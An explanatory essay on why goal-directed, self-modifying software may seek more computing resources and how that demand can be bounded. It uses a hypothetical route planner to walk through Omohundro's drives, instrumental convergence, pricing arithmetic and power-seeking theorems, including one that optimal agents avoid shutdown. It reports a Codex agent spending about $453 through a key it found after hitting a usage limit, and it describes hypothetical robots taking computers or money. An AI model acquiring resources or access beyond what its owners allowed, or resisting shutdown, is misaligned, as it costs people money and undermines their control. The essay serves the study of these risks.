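# Why self-modifying software may seek more computing resources, and how its demand can be bounded

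## Self-modifying software and the resources it runs on

Self-modifying software is software that changes its own code, learned parameters, settings or number of running copies. Programmers have written it for decades, often for mundane reasons. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that some programs alter their own code to make reverse-engineering harder, and some computer viruses do so to avoid being recognised by scanners. These changes don't make the program better at its job. Yampolskiy uses "self-improvement" only for changes that do, and "recursive self-improvement" for changes that also make the program better at improving itself.

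All software runs on computing resources (compute for short): processor time, memory, storage and network bandwidth, and the machines that supply them. If a program can alter itself, the amount it needs can change without any decision by whoever pays for the compute. If the program also pursues a goal, more machines may help it reach that goal. This raises the questions of when such software will seek more compute and how its demand can be limited.

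### A program with a goal

Suppose a delivery company uses a program, the planner, to choose routes for its forty vans. The planner runs on one rented server. Each evening it receives the next day's addresses, and by six in the morning it must have a route for every van. The company has given it the goal of keeping total driving time low. The planner may edit its own code. It may also request more servers from the company's cloud provider, which supplies them if the company's account rules allow it.

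The planner is goal-directed, meaning it ranks possible outcomes and picks the action it estimates will lead to the best ones. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, describes how such a program works. It has a clearly specified goal, lists its available actions, predicts the immediate and later effects of each, chooses the action most likely to serve the goal, and then updates its beliefs based on what actually happened. Its preferences stay separate from its beliefs, so learning that a road has closed does not change the planner's preference for short drives.

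Low driving time is the planner's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Fresh traffic data is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because the data helps it achieve something else. If the data stopped shortening routes, the planner would have no use for it. "Goal" here describes how a program ranks outcomes and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

Outcomes are rarely certain, so the program has to weigh them. Suppose a van can cross a river by a bridge that takes 60 minutes nine days out of ten and 120 minutes on the tenth, when the bridge lifts for a ship. The ring road always takes 70 minutes. The bridge averages 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120 = 66 minutes, so the planner sends the van over the bridge, although the ring road would be 50 minutes faster one day in ten. The planner is choosing by expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted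 by their probabilities.

Marginal value is the gain from one more unit of a resource. If the first hour of searching for better routes saves the vans five hours of driving, the second saves forty minutes and the third saves four minutes, the marginal value of an hour's search is falling fast, though the total saving is still growing. Omohundro gives the example of a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more heart would help more than the same amount of lung, the heart should be larger and the lungs smaller. The balance is right only when the last bit of space would do equal good in either organ. He applies the same rule to dividing a computer between memory and processing.

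Few present-day AI systems contain an explicit table of utilities. For most of them, expected utility is an idealisation that is useful for working out what a goal would favour but less reliable for predicting what a given system will do.

### Four ways for a program to change itself

A program that writes code does not necessarily modify itself. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of AI programs that write software. Repairing a customer's application changes the application, whereas self-modification leaves a lasting change in the agent that did the repair. Similarly, a route planner modifies itself when it changes its search method, but not when it produces tomorrow's routes. Zhou and colleagues sort lasting changes by depth, from an agent's stored notes and tools, through the code that organises its work, to its learned parameters,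 and they observe that deeper changes are harder to trace and undo. A slightly different division is more useful for studying resource use, because a program's settings and its number of copies directly affect how much it can consume.

Learned parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how an AI model responds. One way for a model to change its weights is to write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes training examples and instructions for the update, and an ordinary training step then permanently alters the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the model edits its weights directly, without the training step. An open model with 27 billion parameters received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems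 and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had never seen, and fewer of its answers reached the length limit. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew without changing anything. Smaller models from the same family did worse, and one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

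These are the team's own measurements on a single family of models, and the model "rewrites itself" only indirectly. During a session, the model's own weights stayed fixed while it edited a second set. If it chose to submit the edits, the second set replaced the model in use. Fan and colleagues also limited the computing available, allowing at most twenty test runs of the model per session and preventing its code from starting other programs or reaching the network.

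A coding agent can modify its own software without changing the weights of its language model. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and let the agent edit the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. In each round, the agent proposes several improvements and builds each one separately on the same starting version. It then compares the results and writes a single new version that combines the compatible changes. If this version fails a set of automatic checks, for instance because it will not run, the old version stays. After several rounds, the agent solved more programming tasks than it had at the start.

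The third kind, changing settings, includes changing the program's own limits, and it needs no AI. Unix-type operating systems restrict how many files a program may have open at once. Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* defines the soft limit as the value that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces, and the hard limit as the ceiling up to which an ordinary program may raise its own soft limit. The source code of Go (2022), a programming language, contains a start-up routine that raises a program's soft limit to the maximum without asking anyone. The engineers explain in a comment that some systems set the limit as low as 256, and that even a simple tool for tidying up source code can reach it when working through many files in parallel. An operator who wants a lower limit can lower the hard limit before the program starts, as the release notes for Go 1.19 point out. For an ordinary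 program, the hard limit is a hard cap, a limit that the surrounding system enforces by refusing further resources.

Last, a program can start copies of itself or sub-agents, which are AI processes that work on parts of its task. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has a feature in which the company's model Claude writes a short script that launches other agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, up to 16 of them run at once by default, and a single run can start no more than 1,000, a cap meant to stop runaway loops. The tool also displays a warning once a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure language model use. The warning doesn't pause or limit the run, and it doesn't appear at all in a setting where the user lets Claude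 decide when to launch such runs. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel and produced roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though the scale is plausible given the published caps.

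In one night, the planner could adjust its learned estimates of traffic, replace its search method, raise its own memory limit, and start a second copy to handle the northern half of the city. A meter attached only to the original process would then show its workload halving, even though the company was paying for both processes. The thing to measure is therefore often the lineage, meaning a program together with its rewritten versions, its copies and the processes it starts. The successor model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues belongs to the lineage of the model that wrote it.

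### What the resources do and how a program gets them

Each computing resource relieves a different shortage.

| Resource | What it supplies | What more of it does for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Steps of calculation | Lets it compare more candidate routes before six o'clock |
| Memory | Fast working space that empties when the program stops | Holds a more detailed map and more half-finished plans at once |
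| Storage | Slower space that keeps its contents | Keeps years of traffic records, and earlier versions of the planner's code |
| Network bandwidth | Data moved in or out per second | Brings in live road reports and lets several servers share one search |

A program can, to some extent, trade one computing resource for another. Omohundro gives the example of a system that keeps its data compressed in main memory and unpacks it only when the processor needs it, which uses more computation but reduces data traffic inside the machine. The simplest way to make a program perform better, though, is to give it more resources. Yampolskiy remarks that extra memory, a faster processor or greater bandwidth will trivially improve almost any system. He does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because a program that acquires more memory of the same type has become no better at improving itself.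 It would have to design a faster type of memory. Omohundro argues that because resources help with almost any goal, programs with goals will tend to seek them.

A program on a single machine gets its resources from the operating system. When the planner needs more memory, it requests it from the kernel, which grants or refuses the request. CS50's *getrlimit, setrlimit, prlimit*, a copy of the Linux manual page, explains that when a process reaches its memory limit, the request fails and the program receives an error code. A program with the relevant administrator privilege can set its limits to any value, but it still cannot use more resources than the machine has.

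A cloud account removes that last restriction. NIST, the US standards institute, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of servers, storage and other resources that a customer can obtain quickly, with minimal effort and little contact with the provider. NIST's text, reproduced on the web page *Cloud Computing Definition*, adds that the supply often looks unlimited to the customer, and that the provider meters use and typically charges for it. The planner can get a second server by sending a request with a secret key that identifies the company's account, and no employee of the provider has to look at the request. Only the key's permissions and any limits somebody has set on the account restrain the planner.

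The last way for a program to get more computing power is to buy it. A cloud account lets it buy from the provider its owner picked, but a stored card or prepaid balance lets it buy from other companies too. It can pay another company to do the computation, for example by buying answers from a language model at a per-token price. If the delivery company limits the planner to three servers but leaves it a payment card, the planner can still buy computation elsewhere.

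### Using, wanting and taking

The evidence differs for three claims that people often confuse: that a program uses a lot of computing resources, that it seeks more, and that it takes resources nobody gave it.

A meter can record how much of a resource a program uses, but whether the program wants more depends on its goal and its estimates. A program wants more of a resource if it estimates that having more would raise its expected utility, so that it would choose to get more if a way were open and nothing in its goal outweighed the gain. A program can therefore use a resource heavily without wanting more, or use it lightly and still want more. For example, a planner whose search method cannot spread over several machines may keep its one server fully busy all night and gain nothing from a second. Another planner might leave its server idle for most of the night and request nine more, because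 it needs them all for the ten minutes after the last address arrives. A hard cap of one server would limit the second planner's use, but the planner would still want more.

Whether a program has taken resources without permission depends on what its owner, or whoever else controls the resources, has allowed. The planner that requests nine servers through an account it is authorized to use has taken nothing, even if the company refuses the request. A program can also take resources without having a goal. For example, a faulty loop that launches copies of itself until the machine freezes has taken resources from every other program on it.

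It can be unclear whether software has permission to use a resource. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a session of Codex, the company's coding agent, that reached the usage limit of a customer's subscription in the middle of a large job. By the customer's account, the agent then wrote scripts that continued the job through a separate paid service, using a key it found in the project's files, and spent about $453 in a day. The only evidence for this is his own account. He says the agent didn't break into anything, because the key was in a folder where it was working. The software's access rules allowed the spending, but the customer plainly had not expected it, so whether this counts as taking depends on whether permission is defined by the access rules or by the customer's expectations. The delivery company can settle this in advance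 for its planner by writing down which keys and servers the planner may use and how much money it may spend.

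## How a goal becomes a demand for computing resources

The claim that nearly any goal gives a program a reason to seek resources goes back mainly to Steve Omohundro, who in 2007 ran a company trying to build self-improving software. He argued that a program with a goal will improve itself, that improvement will bring it closer to maximising expected utility, and that a program that maximises expected utility will seek more resources. The conclusion that a program will seek resources can rest on much weaker assumptions than he used, which matters because critics have mostly attacked the second of these claims.

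### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagines a chess-playing machine whose utility is the total number of games it wins. The machine can act in the world as well as on the board, and it can change its own code. Making its search more efficient would help in every later game, so looking for such changes is a good use of its time. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, doubts that locking the code away would prevent self-improvement, because the machine could write a second program to do what it can't do itself.

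Omohundro next cites a theorem from economics, which he reads as showing that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it maximises expected utility. By a vulnerability he means a flaw that uses up resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in a circle, burning fuel to end up where the trip began. Omohundro also recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for a month. Evolution removes a flaw like that only if bumpers are common enough to leave the birds with fewer offspring, whereas a self-modifying program can look for its own flaws before they do any harm. In the later talk he adds that a program will repair its flaws only if the repair doesn't use too many resources.

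All computation and physical work use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so with more of them the robot can win more games. Omohundro describes self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says the robot would seek computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Because its goal is only about chess, it has no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and rivals can't have them.

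All of this reasoning is about a hypothetical machine. None of the talks reports an experiment, and Omohundro told his Stanford audience in 2007 that nobody had yet built the kind of self-improving system he meant. His shortest version of the argument, in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, is that if a robot's goal is to play good chess and more resources would help it do so, it should try to get more resources. Applying this to a real system requires checking whether more resources would help that system reach its goal.

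In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls the pull towards resources a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also lists drives towards efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. A goal can override a drive. If the robot's goal also penalised using other people's computers heavily enough, the robot would leave them alone, though it would win fewer games. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. With either wording, the claim is about which actions would serve the goal.

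### The Resource Balance Principle

Before a program gets more memory, it can make better use of the memory it has. Under Omohundro's Resource Balance Principle, which lay behind his example of the heart and lungs, a system uses a resource optimally when the last unit yields the same gain in every part. He derives the principle in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) from two programs that share a fixed amount of memory.

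The model starts with a single program. More memory usually lets the program run faster, because it can store answers instead of working them out again. At the extreme, it becomes one huge table and only looks answers up. Extra memory never slows the program down in this model, and each further megabyte generally saves less time than the one before.

Now give the first program s megabytes out of a total of S, and the second program the remaining S − s. Their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s), and the aim is to make the sum as small as possible. Moving a little memory from the second program to the first changes the sum at the rate T₁′(s) − T₂′(S − s), where the prime marks a rate of change. At the best split this difference is zero, so

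T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s).

One more megabyte would speed up both programs equally. If instead a megabyte would speed up the first program by three seconds and losing it would slow the second by only one, moving it from the second to the first would save two seconds overall.

The same reasoning applies to processor time, the accuracy of each calculation, and the effort a program spends deciding what to do. Omohundro argues that a program will stop deliberating about how long to deliberate, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more deliberation.

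The rule depends on diminishing returns. Suppose two programs each need ten gigabytes to start, on a machine that has only ten. If each gets five, one more megabyte helps neither, so the equation holds even though neither program runs. Giving all ten to one program would be better.

The principle divides up a fixed stock, but the same comparison can be used to decide whether the stock should grow. Once every part of the delivery company's route planner would gain equally from another gigabyte, that gain is the value of a gigabyte to the whole planner. The planner benefits from more memory as long as a gigabyte costs less than this value. Rewriting its code can raise or lower the value.

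### From one robot to many goals

Bostrom restated the argument in a form that relies less on economics. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include acquiring resources, surviving, keeping the same final goals, reasoning better and developing better technology. The agent has to be good at working out means to ends, but it doesn't have to be perfectly consistent.

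Bostrom thinks a machine may seek more than a modest amount of computing resources even if it has no rivals to impress and no taste for luxury. More computing would let it run faster and for longer, keep backups and strengthen its defences. Even if it cared only about what happens on one planet, it could use computers elsewhere to calculate how best to run that planet. He expects resources to become easier to acquire as technology matures, so small gains could still justify further expansion.

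The chess robot has an open-ended goal, which it can always achieve to a higher degree by winning another game. A satiable goal has a highest degree of achievement, but two well-known examples suggest that it may not be safer. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to speed up the search. A proof would complete the goal, but nobody knows how much searching a proof requires, so until then more computing might always help. Bostrom's example is a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips. It could still be slightly unsure that it had made 32 and that they met the specification, so it could keep checking and gather resources to check more reliably, even though each check would add less certainty than the last.

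Bostrom's paperclip case assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. He also says that expansion may not be worthwhile for some agents, such as those with no easy way to acquire resources and those whose competitors already hold everything within reach.

### What extra options are worth

A short piece of mathematics lies behind these examples. Let A be the set of actions open to a program, and let V(A) be the expected utility of the best action in that set. Suppose that more computing adds actions and removes none, so that the new set B contains everything in A. Then

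V(B) ≥ V(A).

The proof is that the best action in A is still available in B, so the best action in B is at least as good. Adding options without penalty cannot lower the best attainable value.

V(B) is only guaranteed to be at least as great as V(A), which doesn't by itself imply a demand for more resources, though people often draw that conclusion. A program that has stored a best reply to every position in noughts and crosses gains nothing from a second processor. V(B) equals V(A), so the program has no reason to seek the processor or refuse it. A program has a reason to seek more resources only when they allow some new action that is better than all the old ones. How often that happens across different goals is a separate mathematical question.

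The words "at no cost" leave out price, delay, the effort of comparing options, and risk. A planner with a fixed budget can't spend the same dollar on a server and on fresh traffic data. A server that takes ten minutes to start is useless five minutes before the routes are due. Even free options take time to compare, but the formula assumes that the program finds the best one without effort. A planner that rewrites itself to run on two servers may also introduce a bug and have no routes ready by morning.

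Others may also react to a planner's requests or wealth in ways that leave it worse off. The company may suspend a planner that suddenly requests ninety servers. If a provider can see a customer's balance before it quotes a price, a planner with more money may pay more for the same machine. Bostrom makes a similar point about information. The standard model, in which information never has negative value, assumes that other agents can't see what an agent knows.

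Keeping a resource can also use up other resources. Bostrom cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. It no longer needs as much processing, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources could become useful to an AI system that doesn't have them as a final goal, but that this depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

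### How much a program would buy

If server-hours have a price, we can calculate how many the planner would buy. In a hypothetical example, let C be the number of server-hours it buys and p the price of each, as a fraction of the value of a successful night's planning. If that value is $1,000, then p = 0.001 means $1 per server-hour.

Suppose first that the planner either succeeds, which is worth 1, or fails, which is worth nothing. Each server-hour halves the chance of failure, so after C hours that chance is 2^(−C). The planner's net gain is

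1 − 2^(−C) − pC.

It should keep buying until the marginal value of another hour has fallen to the price. The marginal value is ln 2 × 2^(−C), where ln 2 is about 0.693, and setting this equal to p gives

C = log₂(ln 2 / p).

At p = 0.001, the planner buys about 9.4 hours, which leaves a chance of failure of roughly 0.14%. If it can buy only whole hours, it buys nine. The ninth hour cuts the chance of failure by 1/512, which is worth more than 0.001, but the tenth would cut it by only 1/1,024, which is worth slightly less.

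Now suppose the value of the result grows without limit, as the square root of C. Returns still diminish, since four times the computing gives only twice the value. The marginal value is 1/(2√C), so the planner stops buying at C = 1/(4p²). At the same price, it buys 250,000 server-hours, which would take 25,000 servers to fit into a ten-hour night.

| Price per server-hour | Hours bought if each hour halves the chance of failure | Hours bought if value grows as √C |
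|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 250,000 |
| 0.0001 | 12.8 | 25,000,000 |

When the price of computing halves, the first planner buys one more hour and its total bill falls, while the second buys four times as much computing and its bill doubles.

For an open-ended goal, the amount of computing the planner buys depends on how quickly its marginal value falls, so such goals do not always lead to huge purchases. If value grew as the natural logarithm of C, which also has no upper limit, the planner would buy 1,000 hours at p = 0.001. A satiable goal guarantees a ceiling. If full success is worth 1, no purchase costing more than 1 is worthwhile, so the planner never buys more than 1/p hours, however slowly its chances improve.

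That ceiling disappears if the program doesn't count the price. The delivery company told its planner to keep driving time low but didn't mention the cloud bill, so p is zero in the planner's goal. Each further hour of computing halves the remaining chance of failure, so another hour is always worth having. An ordinary company could create the paperclip machine's situation just by leaving the bill out of the goal.

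### Whether real systems maximise anything

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post from the university research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program searches only the chess positions and moves its designers have defined. Its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would never lead it to consider robbing a bank. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, since renting a server is not among the moves they search. The post also concedes that a program whose available actions reach beyond the game could find the tactics Omohundro describes, and that this would be unsurprising. Omohundro's robot is assumed to be such a program. The planner is one too, because it can request servers, as are coding agents that run commands and start other agents. The objection therefore limits the argument to software that has some way of getting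 resources.

A more technical dispute concerns Omohundro's middle step, the claim that a program must maximise expected utility or waste resources. Bostrom was already sceptical of such "coherence arguments" in 2012. A clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. But he argued that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by keeping its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of making them consistent.

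The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorems assume that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or counts them as exactly equal. Thornley argued that an agent that can't compare some options doesn't maximise expected utility but need not lose anything as a result. Suppose the planner can swap plan A for plan B, which is slower but gives the drivers better breaks. Its goal gives no way to compare the two, so it may make the swap. It may then swap B for a third plan, which is the same as A but ten minutes slower, because it can't compare that plan with B either. It would then have a worse version of the plan it started with. It can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Adam Bales also concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that an AI system can avoid exploitation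 without acting as if it maximises expected utility.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its ranking of outcomes still passes up gains. They compared it to a committure whose members each hold a veto. The members could all expect to do better if they agreed in advance on how to trade one aim against another, so an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to close its gaps. But Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule of choice that lets an agent keep its gaps and still avoid such losses. Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies most strongly to self-modifying software, but it shows only that closing the gaps could benefit the agent. A program might never look for that improvement, or making it might take too many resources.

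The demand for computing doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because maximising expected utility is neither sufficient nor necessary to produce it. A program whose only goal is to turn itself off, one of Omohundro's own exceptions, could be consistent and have no use for servers. A planner that can't weigh driving time against drivers' breaks still gains from a second server that finds plans better on both counts. But it has no single marginal value to compare with the price, so the buying rule can't determine how many hours it would choose.

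Language models fit the ideal least well. They are trained to predict text and then to give answers that score highly, and the same model may try to win at chess in one conversation and help its user win in the next. There is still some evidence of order in their choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single scale of utility more closely. But answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence about what a model would do with a cloud account, and forcing a choice between two outcomes can make a ranking look more complete than it is.

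An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from an instruction. "Make these tests pass" can guide it for an afternoon, whatever the model does in other conversations. If the tests keep running out of memory and the agent can request a larger machine, doing so is an obvious next step that requires no lasting utility function. But the instruction doesn't include a value for a passing test. Without that figure, neither the agent nor its owner can work out when another server-hour is no longer worth its price.

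## What the mathematical results on resource-seeking prove

For one goal in one situation, it is easy to check whether extra resources would give a program a better action than any it already has. Showing that they would for most goals requires a model of what resources do, or a way of counting goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) counts goals to prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectures that gathering resources follows.

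### Regions and resources

In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the world consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes an action in each region. It divides its pool of resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Anything that makes an action possible counts as a resource, including energy, matter and technology. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

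Suppose the delivery company's route planner runs on one server, and the accounts department's server is idle all night. The accounts server is one region and the next day's routes are another. The planner's goal covers only driving time, so it assigns the same value to every state of the accounts server. This is what it means for the planner to be indifferent to that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if every action returns all the resources it needed and at least one also produces something new. Using the idle server is a cheap lunch if the planner needs only a password, which it still has afterwards. Let u be the highest value the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch supplies the resources for a plan worth more than u, and the cheap lunch needs nothing that the plan uses elsewhere,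 then every optimal plan takes resources from this region.

The proof compares plans that leave the accounts server alone with a plan that uses it. The planner gives the server's state the same fixed value in both cases. Apart from that value, a plan that leaves the server alone achieves at most u, while a plan that uses it achieves more than u, so leaving it alone can't be optimal.

The result still holds if the agent gives a little weight to what happens in the region. If the planner counts the worst possible disruption to the accounts department as equal to ten minutes of driving, and the extra server would save thirty minutes, every optimal plan still includes taking the server. If the disruption counted as forty minutes, the theorem would no longer apply. The model also predicts that an agent will trade for resources only while trade brings in more than taking them would.

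The theorem covers only a "cheap lunch", a plan in which every step returns the resources it used. Renting a server doesn't qualify, because the rent doesn't come back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to build and repay it later, but even these fail a strict reading of the definition, because the building step doesn't return the energy it used. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, which rules out any risk of being noticed and locked out. It therefore fits a program that uses an idle machine with a password it already holds. For a cloud account that charges by the hour, comparing the marginal value of more computing with its price is more useful.

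"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy model, the Bit Universe, to show that an agent can have reason to use up nearly all of a region it does not value. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It values 1s, but more in some regions than in others. If it gives no weight to the 1s in one region, and the other regions contain at least m zeros at the start, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the unvalued region, or all but one.

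Giving the region some weight doesn't protect it, because the agent then sets some of the region's cells to 1, burns others, and leaves at most one 0. Part of a worthless region would survive if there were too little useful work elsewhere. If the worthless region had three cells and the other regions contained a single 0 and otherwise only 1s, one unit of energy would be enough to change that 0 to a 1, and the agent would have no reason to burn the other two cells.

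Computing power hardly appears in these results. The agent finds the best plan without searching, so a faster processor would not help it think. It seeks resources only to carry out a plan it already has, whereas Omohundro's chess robot seeks computers partly to find better moves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a rough way to represent computing power in the model, in which an agent can act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. They leave to future work whether agents with limited reasoning seek computing power.

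### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues ask which choice is best for the largest number of goals, so they don't need a model of resources. For example, the planner must decide at midnight whether to rent a second server. If it declines, the only possible outcome is ordinary routes. If it rents the server, it can choose among three outcomes: shorter routes, longer breaks for the drivers, or spare time for late parcels.

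Suppose we don't know which ending the planner's goal favours. We draw a reward for each of the four endings independently from the same continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie is zero. Each ending then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The planner can reach three of the four only by renting, so the probability that the best ending requires renting is 3/4.

Listing the possible rankings gives the same answer. Four endings can be ranked in 24 ways. Ordinary routes come first in six of them, and an ending that requires the second server comes first in the other 18.

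Turner and colleagues generalise this using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI programs learn from numerical rewards. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

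They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent had no control over, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, not the number of machines it controls.

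If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the planner's power after declining is 1/2, the average of one draw. Its power after renting is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This matches the probability of 3/4 only because of the even spread, since another distribution would change the power but not the probability.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" also needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list its relabellings, which are all the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. If the planner's four endings have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 relabellings, and renting is best in 18. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many relabellings support it as contradict it. Every relabelling counts equally, however unlikely it would be in a real system.

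The theorem on options compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, here renting more computing resources and declining to rent them. Suppose that everything the agent could do after declining has a counterpart among the things it could do after renting, once we rename the states. Then renting is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate. Under slightly different conditions, renting also leads to at least as much power as declining.

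The theorem on average reward applies to an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward (γ = 1). Such an agent eventually repeats a cycle of states or stays in one state forever. If one set of these endings contains a renamed copy of a smaller set, then for most reward functions the agent ends up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions these agents avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands. Survival is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

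An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### If renting closes options

The answer of 3/4 assumes that renting costs nothing, that the planner can pick any of the three endings, and that the endings' values under its goal are independent. Changing any of these assumptions can remove or reverse the preference for renting.

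Suppose the server comes with a contract that uses up the month's budget. The planner can then reach only one ending if it rents, and three if it declines. By the same count, the probability of renting is now 1/4, and the theorem on options implies that declining is more likely.

If the planner can decline now and rent an hour later, it can still reach all four endings after waiting. Waiting is then never worse than renting at once, as long as the delay does no harm. The theorem requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of states, so it doesn't imply that renting is better in this case.

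A price also changes the result. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, let the rent reduce the reward of each ending behind renting by c. The probability that renting is still best is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

At c = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range of rewards, renting is best only about half the time.

| Assumption about renting | Probability that renting is best |
|---|---|
| Free, with a choice of three endings | 0.75 |
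| Costs a tenth of the range of rewards | 0.65 |
| Costs a quarter of the range | 0.50 |
| Costs half the range | 0.27 |
| Free, but chance picks the ending | 0.50 |
| Free, but the goal values all three endings alike | 0.50 |
| Leaves one ending, while declining leaves three | 0.25 |

If the ending is random, the expected reward for renting is the average of the three rewards, which is as likely to be below the reward for declining as above it. If the planner values all three endings equally, they count as one ending.

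### Agents that do not find the best action

Real software rarely finds an optimal course of action. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the optimal agent with any decision procedure that has adjustable settings, such as the rewards it receives. They call a procedure retargetable if changing the settings can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

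Their theorem applies when every setting that leads to the smaller set has n variants that lead to the larger set, and no variant is counted twice. Settings that favour the larger set then outnumber the others by at least n to 1. In the server example, six rankings put ordinary routes first. Swapping ordinary routes with each of the other three endings turns each of these rankings into three new ones, which gives all 18 that favour renting.

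The theorem covers some procedures that nobody would describe as wanting power, such as a program that picks one of the four endings at random, ignoring its rewards. That program will rent the server three times out of four. The theorem doesn't cover a program that always declines to rent it, whatever its settings. "Tends to seek power" in the title describes how often a choice occurs across settings, not how strongly a program pursues anything.

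Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The player can reach many more screens outside the first room than inside it, so a program that maximises a reward for the final screen will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, fails to find the way out whatever the reward, so changing the reward can redirect only an algorithm that explores better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that the tendency will grow as training methods improve. The route planner's equivalent of DQN would be a version that can't work out how to request a server.

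These results have different bearings on computing resources:

| Result | What it establishes | Bearing on computing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap-lunch theorem | An optimal agent takes resources it can use, if taking them uses up nothing and it cares little about where they come from | Covers resources directly, but gives no value to faster thinking |
| Theorem on options | For most reward functions, the action with more possible futures is optimal | Applies only where more computing opens more futures |
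| Theorem on average reward | For most reward functions, the agent avoids shutdown | None directly |
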